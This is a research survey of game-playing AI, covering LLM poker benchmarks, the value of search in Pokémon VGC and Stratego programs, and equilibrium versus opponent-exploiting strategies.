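Newer models have since replaced the ones in these battling tests. We know of no battling or poker scores for the newer models, though some may exist. The results here therefore show how far language models trailed specialists in early 2026, and the gap may have been different by December.

Several newer tests have language models play one another. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, announced that Google DeepMind and Kaggle's public testing platform was adding poker and Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify hidden werewolves through conversation. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the Werewolf ranking in January 2026. *Poker Arena* compares seven models over 50 sessions of 1,000 hands, while Vals AI's *Poker Agent* runs 17 models through 20,000 hands in ten-seat games. These tests rank the models but don't show how they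 compare with specialist programs or strong human players.

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between language models and a specialist program at two-player no-limit hold'em. The researchers work for GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker training, and the program is the company's own. It uses equilibrium search and self-play training, and it beat Slumbot by 0.194 big blinds per hand. Each language model played 5,000 hands against it from a text description, with no tools or search. The researchers corrected the results for luck with AIVAT, a method that cuts the number of hands needed to about a tenth.

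| Player | Result (thousandths of a big blind per hand) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −160 | 30 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −178 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 | 86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −308 | 45 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −600 | 151 |
| Folding whenever possible | −646 | 33 |
| GPT-4 | −1,362 | 256 |

GPT-4 did much worse than a program that always folds, while GPT-5.3, released less than three years later, lost about an eighth as much as GPT-4. Its loss is close to the 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand that four specialist professionals lost to Libratus, but the opponents and conditions differed, so this doesn't mean that GPT-5.3 plays as well as those professionals. Provost and colleagues say the models are progressing towards professional level. All of them lost in March 2026, and GTO Wizard's undated *AI Poker Leaderboard* also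 reports that no major language model has beaten its program.

The best results were slow and expensive to produce. GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands cost $1,915 and took 636 hours, or nearly eight minutes a hand, while ReBeL took under two seconds a hand. In the one direct comparison, more reasoning brought little gain. GPT-5.3 lost 182 per hand at a lower reasoning setting that cost about a quarter as much, and the difference from its result at the higher setting was well within the margin of error.

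Part of the loss came from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 was wrong about its own hand around 2% of the time, usually because it treated cards of different suits as matching or cards of the same suit as different, and the mistake then affected the rest of the hand.

The larger problem was that the models mostly looked for the best action with the cards they held, without considering what they would do with the other hands they might have. When its opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 reraised only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else. An attentive opponent could therefore fold to its reraises unless they had a very strong hand.

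The benchmark doesn't fully penalise such predictability because GTO Wizard's program doesn't adapt to its opponents. The equilibrium attacker in the stay-or-switch turn likewise gains nothing extra from a defender who always stays. Provost and colleagues think the language models are probably highly exploitable, and they plan to add an opponent that adjusts to each player's habits.

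## Does a program need to search during play?

GTO Wizard's poker program searches before it acts, unlike the language models it beat. The benchmark can't show how much of the winning margin came from search, and people who build game programs disagree about how much search matters. Some think training can put everything a player needs into a network, which then picks a move in a few thousandths of a second. Straka and colleagues conclude that, with enough computing power, plain self-play is sufficient for superhuman play at Generals.io. Others think a program has to look ahead from its current position, because no network can be prepared for every position. Yu writes of PokaiTrainer that "the strength is in the search".

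### Searchers against bare policies in VGC

Yu tested this by having programs play each other, mostly in matches of 256 games with the same 16 teams. One program, Greedy, looks one turn ahead and scores positions by counting what each side has left. Another is a policy trained with the VGC-Bench recipe, first by imitating human games and then through 256,000 games of PPO self-play. The others use PokaiTrainer's networks, with or without its search.

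| Winner | Loser | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | PokaiTrainer's networks without search, all versions together | 71% |
| Greedy | PPO policy | 60.5% |
| PPO policy | PokaiTrainer's first-round network without search | 58% |
| PokaiTrainer's first-round network with search | PPO policy | 73% |
| Imitation-only network with search | PPO policy | 70% |
| PokaiTrainer's final network with search | Imitation-only network with search | 80% |

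The first-round network had learned from human records and about 1,000 games of self-play. It lost to the PPO policy without search but won 187 games to 69 with it. Under the Elo formula, search added about 230 points. Yu argues that training compute can't explain the result, because the first round used the least compute of PokaiTrainer's 32.

In VGC, though, search lifted poorly trained networks only to roughly the level of Greedy, a simple one-turn search with no learned judgement. With search, the imitation-only and first-round networks won 51–54% of games against Greedy, and the final network won 78.5%. Self-play accounted for most of the progress beyond Greedy's level.

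The comparison is also a little unfair to policies. PokaiTrainer's networks learned to suggest moves to a search, not to play alone. The PPO policy did learn to play alone, but its 256,000 training games are few for self-play, and Ataraxos had about 640 times as many. The searching programs also used seconds of computing per decision, and Yu gave the policies no equivalent.

Whether more search helped depended on how the extra time was used. Quadrupling the search budget alone gave the final network a 50.8% win rate against its normal version. Considering more moves for both sides at later turns lowered the win rate to 42.6%, because the same number of CFR iterations had to cover a larger table. Quadrupling the budget, considering more of the program's own moves and doubling the iterations at later turns raised it to 63.7%. The best settings took four to six times as long as normal.

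On the ladder, the search's estimates of who would win were more accurate than the network's. Their Brier score, the average squared error of a predicted probability, was 0.171, compared with 0.214 for the network. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25. The improvement is moderate, and early in a battle the search's score was still 0.22.

### What search adds to Ataraxos

Ataraxos allows a cleaner test, because its network was already strong before its builders added search. Sokota and colleagues varied how many continuations the search played out and how many moves each one lasted.

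| Version | Seconds per move | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Move network alone | 0.004 | 2095 |
| 200 continuations of 10 moves | 0.26 | 2169 |
| 1,000 continuations of 10 moves | 0.46 | 2189 |
| 200 continuations of 40 moves | 0.50 | 2189 |
| 1,000 continuations of 40 moves, as used against Niemeijer | 1.26 | 2218 |
| The same, but guessing pieces as if the opponent had played at random | 1.07 | 2148 |
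| The same, but free to depart from the move network | 1.26 | 1733 |

The full search gains 123 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of games against the network alone. The fastest search provides 60% of that gain in a fifth of the time. Search helps even when the guesses about the hidden pieces are poor.

Without the penalty that keeps search close to the move network, the program falls 362 points below the network alone (last row), because the search adapts to quirks of that network that other opponents don't share.

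Results from other games are consistent with a moderate gain from search. In Barrage Stratego, Ataraxos scored 55% against Niemeijer without search and 67% with it, counting draws as half a win, but each figure comes from only 50 games, so the difference could be luck. In dou dizhu, the network beat PerfectDou by 0.152 points a deal on its own and by 0.199 with search, so training supplied about three-quarters of the advantage. In Hanabi, the average score rose with each additional player who used search.

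### Strong play without search

The Generals.io program and DeepNash both won most of their games against people without using lookahead. DeepNash is weaker evidence against search because, according to Sokota and colleagues, researchers thought search with so much hidden information was too hard to attempt. The two results show that strong play doesn't require search, but neither team compared its program with a version that searches, so search might still have improved their play.

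In poker, Libratus needed search to beat another program, losing narrowly without it and winning easily with it. But Fan and Farina's network later beat Slumbot without any search.

A poor search can also play worse than a good policy. *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (2026) tested a card-game search that used determinization, dealing the unseen cards at random before each simulated game. With 60 simulations per move, the search took one to two seconds and lost 66–69% of its games to small trained policies that took 0.0003 seconds. With 120 simulations, it beat an expert opponent 26% of the time, while a version that could see the hidden cards won 85%. The search had no learned evaluation, so the result is better evidence about determinization than about search in general.

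*AlphaDefect* (2026) adds search to a well-trained policy for Slay the Spire 2, a card game in which the player fights scripted monsters. The program searches only in important fights, and only when the policy's most likely move has a probability below 0.9. Search added 2.4 to 5.6 points on new random seeds.

Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, offer a reason why strong policies gain less. Their method continues training the network during the game, from the current position, while penalising it for moving away from its original policy. If that policy has exploitability ε and the penalty has strength η, the total change in both players' strategies is at most

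ε / η,

measured by a divergence that is zero when the new and old strategies are identical. Suppose a game has one decision, the original policy mixes two moves 50–50, and η is 0.2. If ε is 0.01, the new mix can go no further than about 66–34. If ε is 0.001, it can go no further than about 55–45. A policy that is nearly unexploitable leaves the search little room to change anything, for better or worse.

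The proof covers a search over the whole game. The same method applied to a single position can still make a player more exploitable elsewhere. But in small games where Kubicek and colleagues could measure exploitability exactly, search substantially improved weak policies. It slightly worsened strong ones because of random sampling errors. In the much larger game of Battleship, the program won over 80% of games against a copy without the extra training. The bound therefore doesn't rule out useful search in large games, where trained policies may still be far from equilibrium.

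### The 2025 PokéAgent battling contest

Policies and search programs played each other in the PokéAgent Challenge, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The developers of PokéChamp and Metamon organised it and ran a separate Showdown server so that the programs wouldn't disturb human players. It had two battling contests, one in first-generation OU and one in ninth-generation OU, and entrants chose their own teams.

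During practice, from July to October 2025, entrants played about 75,000 battles and could open new accounts at any time to reset their ratings. In late October the organisers cleared the ladders and allowed each team one account. Over two weeks of qualifying, entrants played 35,000 more battles against each other and against the organisers' programs.

Eight teams qualified in each format. The PokéAgent Challenge had first announced that the top eight by Elo would go through. In the end, the top two qualified by Elo and the next six by a Bradley–Terry rating. This method gives each program a strength *s* and chooses the strengths that best fit its whole record, with program *i* beating program *j* with probability

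*s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ).

It is more accurate than Elo for programs that don't change, but it required at least 250 battles, which some entrants might not have had the resources to play. The places awarded by Elo also allowed late comebacks, because an entrant can raise its Elo regardless of its earlier results.

The organisers released some of their programs with the starter kit and kept several stronger ones private. Entrants could play the private programs only on the ladder, so nobody could tune a program against them on their own machine. According to Karten and colleagues, many entrants finished just above the best public program, and those who could compete with the private ones stood out from the field. Neither the organisers' programs nor exact copies of them were eligible for prizes.

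Teams that had extended the public Metamon policies took 13 of the 16 places. Porygon2AI, an independent learned program trained with a league like AlphaStar's, took eighth place in the ninth-generation contest. Foul Play took the other two places, first in the ninth-generation contest and eighth in the first-generation contest.

The qualifiers then played single-elimination brackets in which the first program to win 50 battles won the match. In the first generation, two policies met in the final, and PA-Agent beat 4thLesson 50–28. In the ninth generation, Foul Play narrowly beat PA-Agent in the semifinal and then beat Team Q's policy 50–14 in the final.

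The 13 places are weaker evidence for policies than they seem. The organisers had given every entrant trained networks, millions of recorded battles and a working setup, and adapting these was much easier than building a search program from scratch. The 13 entries are therefore variations on one successful approach, not independent successes. Foul Play, the only search program among the qualifiers, used a handwritten evaluation function and won one of the two formats.

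The evidence on search is more balanced when the private programs are counted. Kadabra3, a search-free Metamon policy that the organisers kept off the prize list, ranked first in the first-generation qualifier and second in the ninth, behind only Foul Play. Foul Play's results varied much more between the two formats.

### What separates the cases

Foul Play's results suggest that search helps more in the ninth generation than in the first, possibly because the game is larger. Karten and colleagues estimate that commonly used options allow about 10²⁴ teams in the first generation and 10³⁸ in the ninth. A policy has to generalise from the teams it has trained against, whereas a search can simulate a new team directly. But size alone doesn't determine whether a program needs search. Metamon's Kakuna has a higher GXE against people in the ninth generation than in the third or fourth, and Ataraxos's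 network copes with 10³³ possible setups in Stratego.

There are more human records for ninth-generation OU than for first-generation OU, so if the amount of human data were the main factor, policies should have had the greater advantage in the ninth generation.

Hidden information is a better explanation, since Foul Play has more to guess in the first generation. But Foul Play's engine is also less reliable there, and Metamon's developers had worked on that format for longer, so we can't separate these causes using the contest results.

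A fast simulator helps policies by supplying more training games. The Generals.io simulator runs up to 42.8 million turns a second on one graphics processor, while Yu measured Showdown at about 500 turns a second in a single process. But PokaiEngine runs about 12,500 turns a second, and VGC battles last only 5–20 turns. At ten turns a battle, one PokaiEngine process would need about a day and a half to simulate as many games as Ataraxos trained on. Choosing the moves with a neural network would take far longer, so simulator speed probably no longer limits self-play in VGC.

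Time per move limits how much a program can search but doesn't show whether searching helps. Generals.io players have half a second, which leaves little time to look ahead, though in Stratego even a quarter-second search helped. VGC players have 45 seconds, but PokaiTrainer's longer search made no clear difference on the ladder.

The amount of training is the best-supported explanation for why search helps some programs more than others. Search added about 230 Elo points to PokaiTrainer's barely trained network and 123 to Ataraxos's strong one, and the true difference may be larger because luck in Pokémon tends to compress rating differences. This comparison is rough, because the two programs play different games and use different kinds of search, but Kubicek and colleagues found the same pattern in small games where only the amount of training varied.

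### Experiments that would decide it

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to change one factor at a time within a single format. They could train one network on only VGC and test it after 250,000, 2.5 million, 25 million and 250 million games. Each test would compare play with and without search, using the same teams and several time limits. If the gain from search shrank towards zero as training grew, search would mainly be a substitute for training. If the gain levelled off well above zero, as the Ataraxos results suggest it might, even a very well-trained policy would play better with search. The comparison should also count the computing power that search uses during play, and allow a policy without search to use the same amount for extra training.

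A simpler experiment would test the role of hidden information. Foul Play could play Kadabra3 in both generations, once normally and once with the opponent's full team revealed. If Foul Play's results improved much more in the first generation than in the ninth, poor guesses about the opponent's team would explain most of its first-generation weakness. If its first-generation results barely improved, the more likely causes would be its engine, its evaluation function or Metamon's particular strength in that format.

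## Predicting the opponent or being impossible to exploit

A program that looks ahead has to assume something about how the opponent will reply, and a trained policy's choices similarly depend on the opponents it met in training. Builders disagree about what to assume. Grigsby and colleagues call prediction the key skill of strong players and trained Metamon to win as often as possible against the range of people who play on Showdown. The poker researchers, and Yu with PokaiTrainer, aimed for an equilibrium, which is safe without predicting the opponent.

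### What the opponent holds and what they will do

Nearly every program uses evidence about what the opponent holds, whether as a list of guesses, a set of probabilities or a memory of the battle, but programs differ on whether to predict the opponent's next move. Some language-model agents leave the model to predict both what the opponent holds and what it will do next. *Porimon* (2026), which extends PokéLLMon, gives the model the battle so far as text, facts about each creature's abilities and items, and exact damage ranges from a calculator.

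| Program | What the opponent holds | What the opponent will do next |
|---|---|---|
| Foul Play | Several complete teams, guessed from usage statistics and the battle so far | Whatever scores well for the opponent in each guessed battle |
| PokaiTrainer | A probability for each selection of four, and a few candidate stat allocations per creature | An equilibrium mix for each selection |
| Metamon | No explicit estimate, only memory of the battle | No explicit estimate |
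| PokéChamp | Common moves, items and statistics, plus a language model's estimate of attack and defence | A few actions that the language model names, with the worst one assumed |
| PokéLLMon, Porimon | Revealed details as text, plus retrieved facts | Whatever the language model infers |
| ReBeL (poker) | A probability for every hand | An equilibrium mix for each hand |
| DeepNash (Stratego) | The types each piece could still be | No explicit estimate |
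| Ataraxos (Stratego) | Complete arrangements from a belief network | Its own move network's choices |

The two kinds of prediction aren't fully separate, because an equilibrium program still relies on a prediction of the opponent's behaviour when it uses past moves to update its beliefs. PokaiTrainer updates its beliefs about the opponent's reserves as if the opponent followed the strategy it calculated for them, so those beliefs will be wrong if real players behave differently.

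### What a correct prediction is worth

Suppose the attacker in the stay-or-switch turn has noticed that this defender stays 80% of the time. The table shows the attacker's chance of winning against that defender, and against one who has worked out the attacker's plan and always switches.

| Attacker's policy | Defender stays 80% of the time | Defender always switches |
|---|---|---|
| Always strike the active creature | 0.72 | 0.40 |
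| Strike 75% of the time | 0.635 | 0.475 |
| Strike 50% of the time (equilibrium) | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Always striking gains 0.17 over equilibrium if the prediction is right and loses 0.15 if the defender has caught on and switches every time. It is the better choice unless the attacker thinks the chance of the second case is above 53%. The prediction doesn't need to be precise, because striking is the best reply to any defender who stays more than 37.5% of the time.

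Evidence of an opponent's habits is hard to get. An equilibrium defender would stay at least four times in five similar turns about 7% of the time, so seeing four stays in five doesn't establish a habit. Battles also rarely repeat the same situation five times.

On a ladder, a program can avoid this problem by predicting the average player. If most people stay too often, always striking will raise its rating, and an opponent who meets it once has little chance to notice. Metamon's training objective rewards this kind of play. Its network can also choose moves that reveal information when that helps it win. Grigsby and colleagues suggest that giving the network earlier battles against the same player might let it adapt over a best-of-three set.

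### Two search rules that draw level

Yu tested how much the equilibrium calculation matters by replacing CFR in PokaiTrainer with decoupled UCT, the upper-confidence rule that Foul Play uses. The network, simulator, shortlists, beliefs and tree-growing method stayed the same. UCT ran ten times as many iterations as CFR, which added 21% to the search time per game.

Over 2,048 games, the decoupled version won 51.7% against the CFR version, with a 95% confidence interval from 49.5% to 53.8%. Against Greedy, a simple one-turn search, the decoupled version won 85.5% of games and the CFR version won 78.5%. These results alone give no reason to prefer the equilibrium method.

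Yu then took 400 saved positions and calculated how much the two players could gain, in total, by switching to their best replies. This total is zero at an exact equilibrium. With a loss scored as −1 and a win as +1, it was 0.24 for the decoupled search and 0.0009 for CFR.

In poker, too, programs that did well against each other could still be easy to exploit. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) notes that the top three programs in that year's computer competition were separated by less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand in each match between them. Yet programs of this kind lost heavily to local best response. In limit hold'em, where researchers can calculate exploitability exactly, Moravčík and colleagues found no discernible relationship between a program's exploitability and its head-to-head results.

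Head-to-head results can form a cycle. In *VGC-Bench*, three agents trained on a single team each beat one of the others, by 83–17, 83–17 and 62–38, so which agent looks strongest depends on which others are tested.

### An opponent that sees the strategy

Measuring the exploitability of a full VGC battle would require the best reply to the program's strategy at every point in the game, which is far too much to compute. Local best response, which Lisý and Bowling introduced, is a cheap substitute. In poker it works like this:

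1. It begins by treating every hand the tested program could hold as equally likely.
2. After each action, it asks the program how often it would have acted that way with each hand, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.
3. For each of its own options, it calculates the expected winnings, assuming that if the program doesn't fold immediately, both players will check or call until the end.
4. It takes the best option.

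Local best response is a legal way to play, so on average it can't win more than the best possible reply. Its winnings are therefore a lower bound on the program's exploitability, but the bound can be very loose. For example, a program that always calls loses about 50 big blinds per hand to the best reply. Local best response wins nothing from it if limited to folding and calling, 34 big blinds per hand if it can also bet in every round, and 49 if it can bet only in the last two rounds.

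Yu's version has more information. On each turn it is given the exact probabilities from which PokaiTrainer will draw its move, but not the move drawn. It is also told which four creatures PokaiTrainer has brought, and it looks up the best reply in PokaiTrainer's payoff tables. A result of 50% means it found nothing to exploit. Each figure below comes from 256 games and has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

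| How PokaiTrainer chose its move | Informed opponent's win rate against CFR | Informed opponent's win rate against decoupled search |
|---|---|---|
| Drew from its calculated mix | 49.6% | 83.6% |
| Squared the probabilities first, as on the ladder | 52.3% | 72.7% |
| Always played the likeliest move | 77.7% | 74.6% |

The informed opponent gained nothing against the full CFR mix but won five games in six against the decoupled one. The bottom row shows that an equilibrium strategy protects a program only if the program randomizes. In the 2,048-game match, both versions always played their top choice, and the informed opponent beat them about equally often when they played that way.

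The decoupled search did worst when it drew moves from its own mix. Its most-tried action accounted for only about a fifth of its tries, so it often drew weak moves. Yu describes the search as a poorly converged baseline. A moderately longer search would probably not close the gap, since ten times the iterations had reduced its distance from equilibrium only from 0.43 to 0.24. Foul Play uses the same rule with a different engine, evaluation and time budget, so the 83.6% doesn't measure how exploitable Foul Play is.

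The 49.6% result is also limited in what it shows. The informed opponent relies on PokaiTrainer's payoff tables, so it shares any errors in the value network's estimates. It considers only moves on the shortlists, and it plays as PokaiTrainer would at team preview and when replacing fainted creatures. The test shows that CFR solves the tables correctly, but it can't detect errors in the tables, such as the network's overestimates of PokaiTrainer's chances early in a battle.

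An opponent that learns by playing whole battles could find such errors. *VGC-Bench* trained one against each of four agents, starting from a network that imitated people, and after three million training steps it won about 100% of its games against all four. Those agents chose moves without searching, so the result doesn't show that PokaiTrainer is equally easy to exploit. Yu doesn't report a similar test, which would take a lot of computation. At PokaiTrainer's median of 2.7 seconds per decision, three million decisions made one after another would take about 94 days.

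### Exploiting an opponent at limited risk

A program can choose a strategy between full exploitation and pure equilibrium play. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines safe opponent exploitation as trying to profit from the opponent's mistakes while still guaranteeing at least the equilibrium value on average.

A common method, the restricted Nash response, gives up a controlled amount of that guarantee. The program builds a model of the opponent, then solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability *p* and plays freely otherwise. At *p* = 0 the solution is an equilibrium strategy, and at *p* = 1 it is the best reply to the model.

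In the stay-or-switch turn, with a model that stays 80% of the time, the attacker keeps to the equilibrium until *p* reaches about 0.47 and then always strikes. Better compromises are possible in larger games. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) tested the method in Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. Against one opponent that made small errors across many decisions, *p* = 0.5 captured 46% of the possible gain with 6% of the exploitability of a full best reply, whereas in the stay-or-switch turn half the gain comes with half the exploitability.

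Li and Huang's program counts how often the opponent takes each action in similar situations. It treats a habit as real only when it is confident that the frequency differs from equilibrium play by more than ten percentage points. Before using a counter-strategy, it calculates how much a perfect opponent could win from it, and discards the strategy if that amount exceeds a set limit. A mistaken model can therefore reduce the program's profit, but can't push its expected loss beyond the limit. Against 24 scripted opponents, the program gained 6.2 times as much as a rule that waited for proof of profit before exploiting them. A cruder method, which mixed equilibrium play with a full best reply to the same model, exceeded the limit 13.6-fold.

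Neither the safety check nor the counting transfers easily to Pokémon. The check needs an exact best reply, which is available only in small games, and Jeary and Turrini point out that current methods don't scale even to full no-limit hold'em. The program played 800 hands against each opponent and first looked for habits after 40, yet it often lacked enough evidence in a larger version of the game. A best-of-three VGC set has at most about 60 turns, and few of them are alike.

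*Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) explains that hidden information also makes counting harder, because a player can't just tally an opponent's choices without seeing the private information behind them. If a group of defenders stays 60% of the time overall, all of them might have the Grass creature and stay 60% of the time. Or half might have it and stay only 20% of the time, while the other half always stay because they have nothing to switch to. If the attacker knows that a defender has the Grass creature, it should strike in the first case and aim at the replacement in the second.

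Another approach is to train a network to recognise an opponent's habits. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, gave a poker program a record of every earlier hand against its current opponent. They trained it against past versions of itself and a set of deliberately flawed players, including one who almost always raises and one who almost always folds. In Leduc hold'em it won 1.10 big blinds per hand from these flawed players and 1.16 from flawed players it hadn't met in training. When the researchers hid the earlier hands, it won only 0.54 and 0.52, so about half the profit came from using the opponent's history. The program still played close to evenly against an equilibrium strategy. However, none of the flawed players adapted to it, so the test doesn't show how it would do against an opponent who set a false pattern and then switched.

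*StratFormer* (2026) shows how hard it can be to exploit opponents while staying safe. The program learns to model opponents before it learns to exploit them, and it gained against 8 of 12 opponents it hadn't trained on, by an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand. A version without the separate phases gained 0.111 but lost 0.101 per hand against equilibrium play. A version with a fixed, stronger pull towards equilibrium stayed safe but made no profit.

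### Whether people learn to beat it

Best-of-three sets give a limited test of whether people can exploit PokaiTrainer, since an opponent who learns its habits should do better in later games. Yu counted results by game number over three ladder runs, two of 75 sets each and a third of 142 sets with stronger teams.

| Game in the set | PokaiTrainer's record | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 156–136 | 53.4% |
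| Second | 141–138 | 50.5% |
| Third | 68–42 | 61.8% |

The results show no sign of a decline. The record for first games includes 13 sets that the opponent abandoned. Third games happen only after a split, so each of those opponents had already beaten the program once. The high figure for third games is probably partly luck, since 110 games leave a standard error of nearly five percentage points. PokaiTrainer keeps its estimates of the opponent's statistics between games, but this doesn't explain the high figure, since it went 39–30 in third games when it had already seen all six of the opponent's creatures and 29–12 when the opponent brought one it hadn't seen.

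Two games are very little time to learn an unfamiliar player's habits, and the ladder opponents didn't know they were facing a program. Private matches gave people a better chance. Between 28 August and 20 September 2026, 13 users challenged PokaiTrainer to 83 matches. After each game, the program posted the mix it had calculated for itself and for its opponent at every decision. It won 98 of the 154 games (64%).

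Two of those users played 45 of the matches. Against the more active one, the program won 27 of the first 36 games and 21 of the next 36. Luck alone would produce a drop at least that large about one time in ten. Against the other, it won 10 of the first 17 games and 12 of the next 17. Yu concludes that the data neither show nor rule out adaptation by a persistent opponent.

Other Pokémon programs have done worse against people who could study them. Strong players learned to beat the *VGC-Bench* agent after enough games, and live audiences learned to exploit PokéChamp. Karten and colleagues acknowledge that this is possible because PokéChamp's way of modelling opponents doesn't change.

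The strongest evidence for fixed strategies comes from games other than Pokémon. Ataraxos and the Generals.io program beat top players who could study them over repeated games. Neither program tried to exploit its opponent, so the results don't show whether also learning opponents' habits would have let them win by more.

### Tests that would settle it

A direct test would match several VGC experts against a frozen version of PokaiTrainer over long series. The experts should know that it never adapts, be able to review every game, and earn money for each win, as Niemeijer did against Ataraxos. Half could face the CFR version and half the decoupled one, without knowing which. If the equilibrium calculation protects the program, the decoupled version's win rate should fall faster as the experts learn.

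Each version would need to play about 800 games for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point fall between the first and second halves of the series. Four experts could split those games at 200 each, which is fewer than the 256 that the best Generals.io player completed.

A second experiment would measure how much equilibrium play gives up against typical ladder players. One version of PokaiTrainer could keep its current strategy, and another could play a restricted response to a model of those players. If the second version climbed higher on the ladder but lost more to the informed experts, each school would be right about one kind of opponent. The size of each difference would show how much exploitation a program should risk in anonymous ladder games and in tournaments where opponents have studied its earlier matches.

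## Does skill carry over from one team to another?

Opponents who have studied a program's earlier matches can also bring a different team, which may force the program into a matchup it has never played. Poker and Stratego players don't have this problem, because everyone uses the same deck or the same 40 pieces. A Pokémon player has to choose a team beforehand, then play it against whatever the opponent brings. VGC players keep one team for a whole tournament, so they can practise it thoroughly, but any opponent may bring an unfamiliar team.

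Choosing a team is hard because its strength depends on the mix of teams other people are playing, which players call the metagame. Suppose there are only three teams. A beats B in 65% of games, B beats C in 65%, and C beats A in 65%.

| Teams that opponents bring | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% A, 50% B, 30% C | 53% | 51.5% | 45.5% |
| 60% A, 20% B, 20% C | 50% | 44% | 56% |

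If many players switch to A because it is winning, C goes from the worst choice to the best, although nobody has learned to play it better. The only stable mix has a third of the players on each team.

### How many teams there are

*VGC-Bench* estimates that the previous official games, Pokémon Scarlet and Violet, allowed about 10¹³⁹ teams. Choosing four moves from about 100 for a single creature gives 3.9 million options. Multiplying by three abilities, 223 items, two genders, 19 types for Terastallization and about five billion arrangements of statistics gives 5 × 10²⁰ versions of each species. A team has six creatures, and there are about 2 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose six species from 750.

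This total is a poor guide to how many teams a program needs to handle. The statistics alone contribute a factor of 10⁵⁸, and many of those arrangements differ by only a point or two. Most combinations of moves and items are also useless.

The number of matchups between sensible teams is a better guide to the difficulty, and it grows with the square of the number of teams. Two players who draw from the same 64 teams can meet in 2,080 pairings, including those where both have the same team. The 663 teams in PokaiTrainer's training pool allow about 220,000. OpenAI Five avoided most of this problem in Dota 2 by playing with only 17 heroes, which still allow about 4.9 million pairings of two five-hero teams.

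### Training on 1, 4, 16 and 64 teams

*VGC-Bench* tests how well programs cope as the number of teams grows. Its dataset contains more than 700,000 ninth-generation VGC battles from Showdown, all with open team sheets. These sheets show every creature's moves and items, so reconstructing what each player saw takes much less guesswork than it did for Metamon.

They compared 11 players:

- Three follow fixed rules. One moves at random, one always uses its most powerful move, and one scores moves by factors such as type advantage and accuracy.
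- One is a small language model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, which receives a text description of the battle and a list of legal actions.
- One is a network that imitates the human players in the logs.
- Three networks learn through PPO against different opponents. In self-play, the opponent is the current network. In fictitious play, it is a past version chosen at random. In double oracle, the program tabulates how its past versions do against one another, calculates an equilibrium mix of them, and draws opponents from that mix.
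- Three more networks use the same PPO methods but begin as copies of the imitation network.

In every game, each side drew a team at random from the training set. The researchers repeated the training five times with different selections of teams, and most pairs of players played 1,000 games against each other.

The three networks that began by imitating people took the top three places at every team count. They performed almost equally with four or more teams, so starting from human games mattered more than how the program chose its opponents. The language model ranked above only the random player, but the researchers gave it no tools and say that a stronger one is possible.

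They then compared the best network from each team count, once using a team that all four had trained on and once using 72 teams that were new to all of them.

| Network trained on | Win rate against the one-team network, familiar team | Win rate against the one-team network, unseen teams |
|---|---|---|
| 4 teams | 30% | 60% |
| 16 teams | 26% | 63% |
| 64 teams | 30% | 67% |

The specialist won about 70% of games with its own team and lost most games with unfamiliar ones. On unseen teams, a network trained on 16 teams beat one trained on four 55% of the time, and a network trained on 64 beat the 16-team one 56% of the time. Under the Elo formula, those are gains of about 33 and 45 points, so the benefit of training on more teams showed no sign of levelling off at 64.

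The losses on the familiar team may come from too little practice. If the 64-team network had no more training in total than the specialist, it had about one sixty-fourth as much with each team. The experiment doesn't show whether a network with 64 times the training could match the specialist on its own team while keeping its advantage with other teams.

The unseen teams weren't always very different from the training teams. The researchers scored their similarity from 0 to 1 by comparing species, items, moves, abilities and statistics. The average was slightly above 0.5, but the highest score was about 0.95, so at least one "unseen" team was nearly a copy. The win rates also compare the networks only with one another, so a network that beats a specialist two-thirds of the time may still be weak if the specialist is playing badly.

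The design also changes two things at once, because a network that trains on 64 teams has to play all 64 as well as face them, while a tournament player has to play only one. Training a network to play a single team against all 64 would mean learning 64 matchups instead of 2,080, and would be a closer test of what tournaments require.

### One team against three people

The researchers chose their self-play network with a single team for matches against people, and both sides used that team. The network won all five games against an intermediate player and two of five against an advanced player, Jiaheng Hu, one of the researchers. It won at least one game against Aaron Traylor, who has competed in several World Championships and won the 2020 Dallas Regional.

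All three played five games in a row, could think for as long as they liked, and were told to look for ways to exploit the program. The researchers call these results anecdotal. The matches also removed most of what makes VGC difficult, since the network knew its opponent's team as well as its own.

Programs trained from scratch to exploit the specialised network had noticeably more trouble than they did against networks with more teams. Specialising gave almost no protection against exploiters that started by imitating people.

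### How programs get their teams

Programs that need a team usually use one that people built. *VGC-Bench* and Yu both took their teams from VGCPastes, a public collection that includes successful tournament teams. In the PokéAgent Challenge, entrants chose their own teams, so PA-Agent's first place reflects its builders' choice of teams as well as its play.

In 2023, Simão Reis and three colleagues published a method that tries to automate the choice of team. According to *VGC-Bench*, it alternates between a team builder and a balancer. The builder evolves teams of six to win as often as possible against the teams currently in use. The balancer then changes creatures' statistics or moves to make neglected creatures more attractive, and the builder searches again. The balancer would be more useful to game designers than to players, who can't change the creatures.

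*VGC-Bench* suggests another approach for future work, in which a strong battle program rates candidate teams and a search algorithm looks for higher-rated ones. Yu hasn't built a team builder either, but has tried the rating step on a large scale.

### Rating 648 builds

Yu had PokaiTrainer play both sides of about 18,000 games with 648 public builds, then rated the builds with the Bradley–Terry method that the PokéAgent organisers used for programs. A typical build played 48 games, so luck alone shifts its measured win rate by about seven percentage points. Reliably detecting a five-point advantage would take roughly 800 games per build, or about 250,000 games for the whole collection, three times as many as PokaiTrainer played in training. The ratings would also go out of date as players changed their teams.

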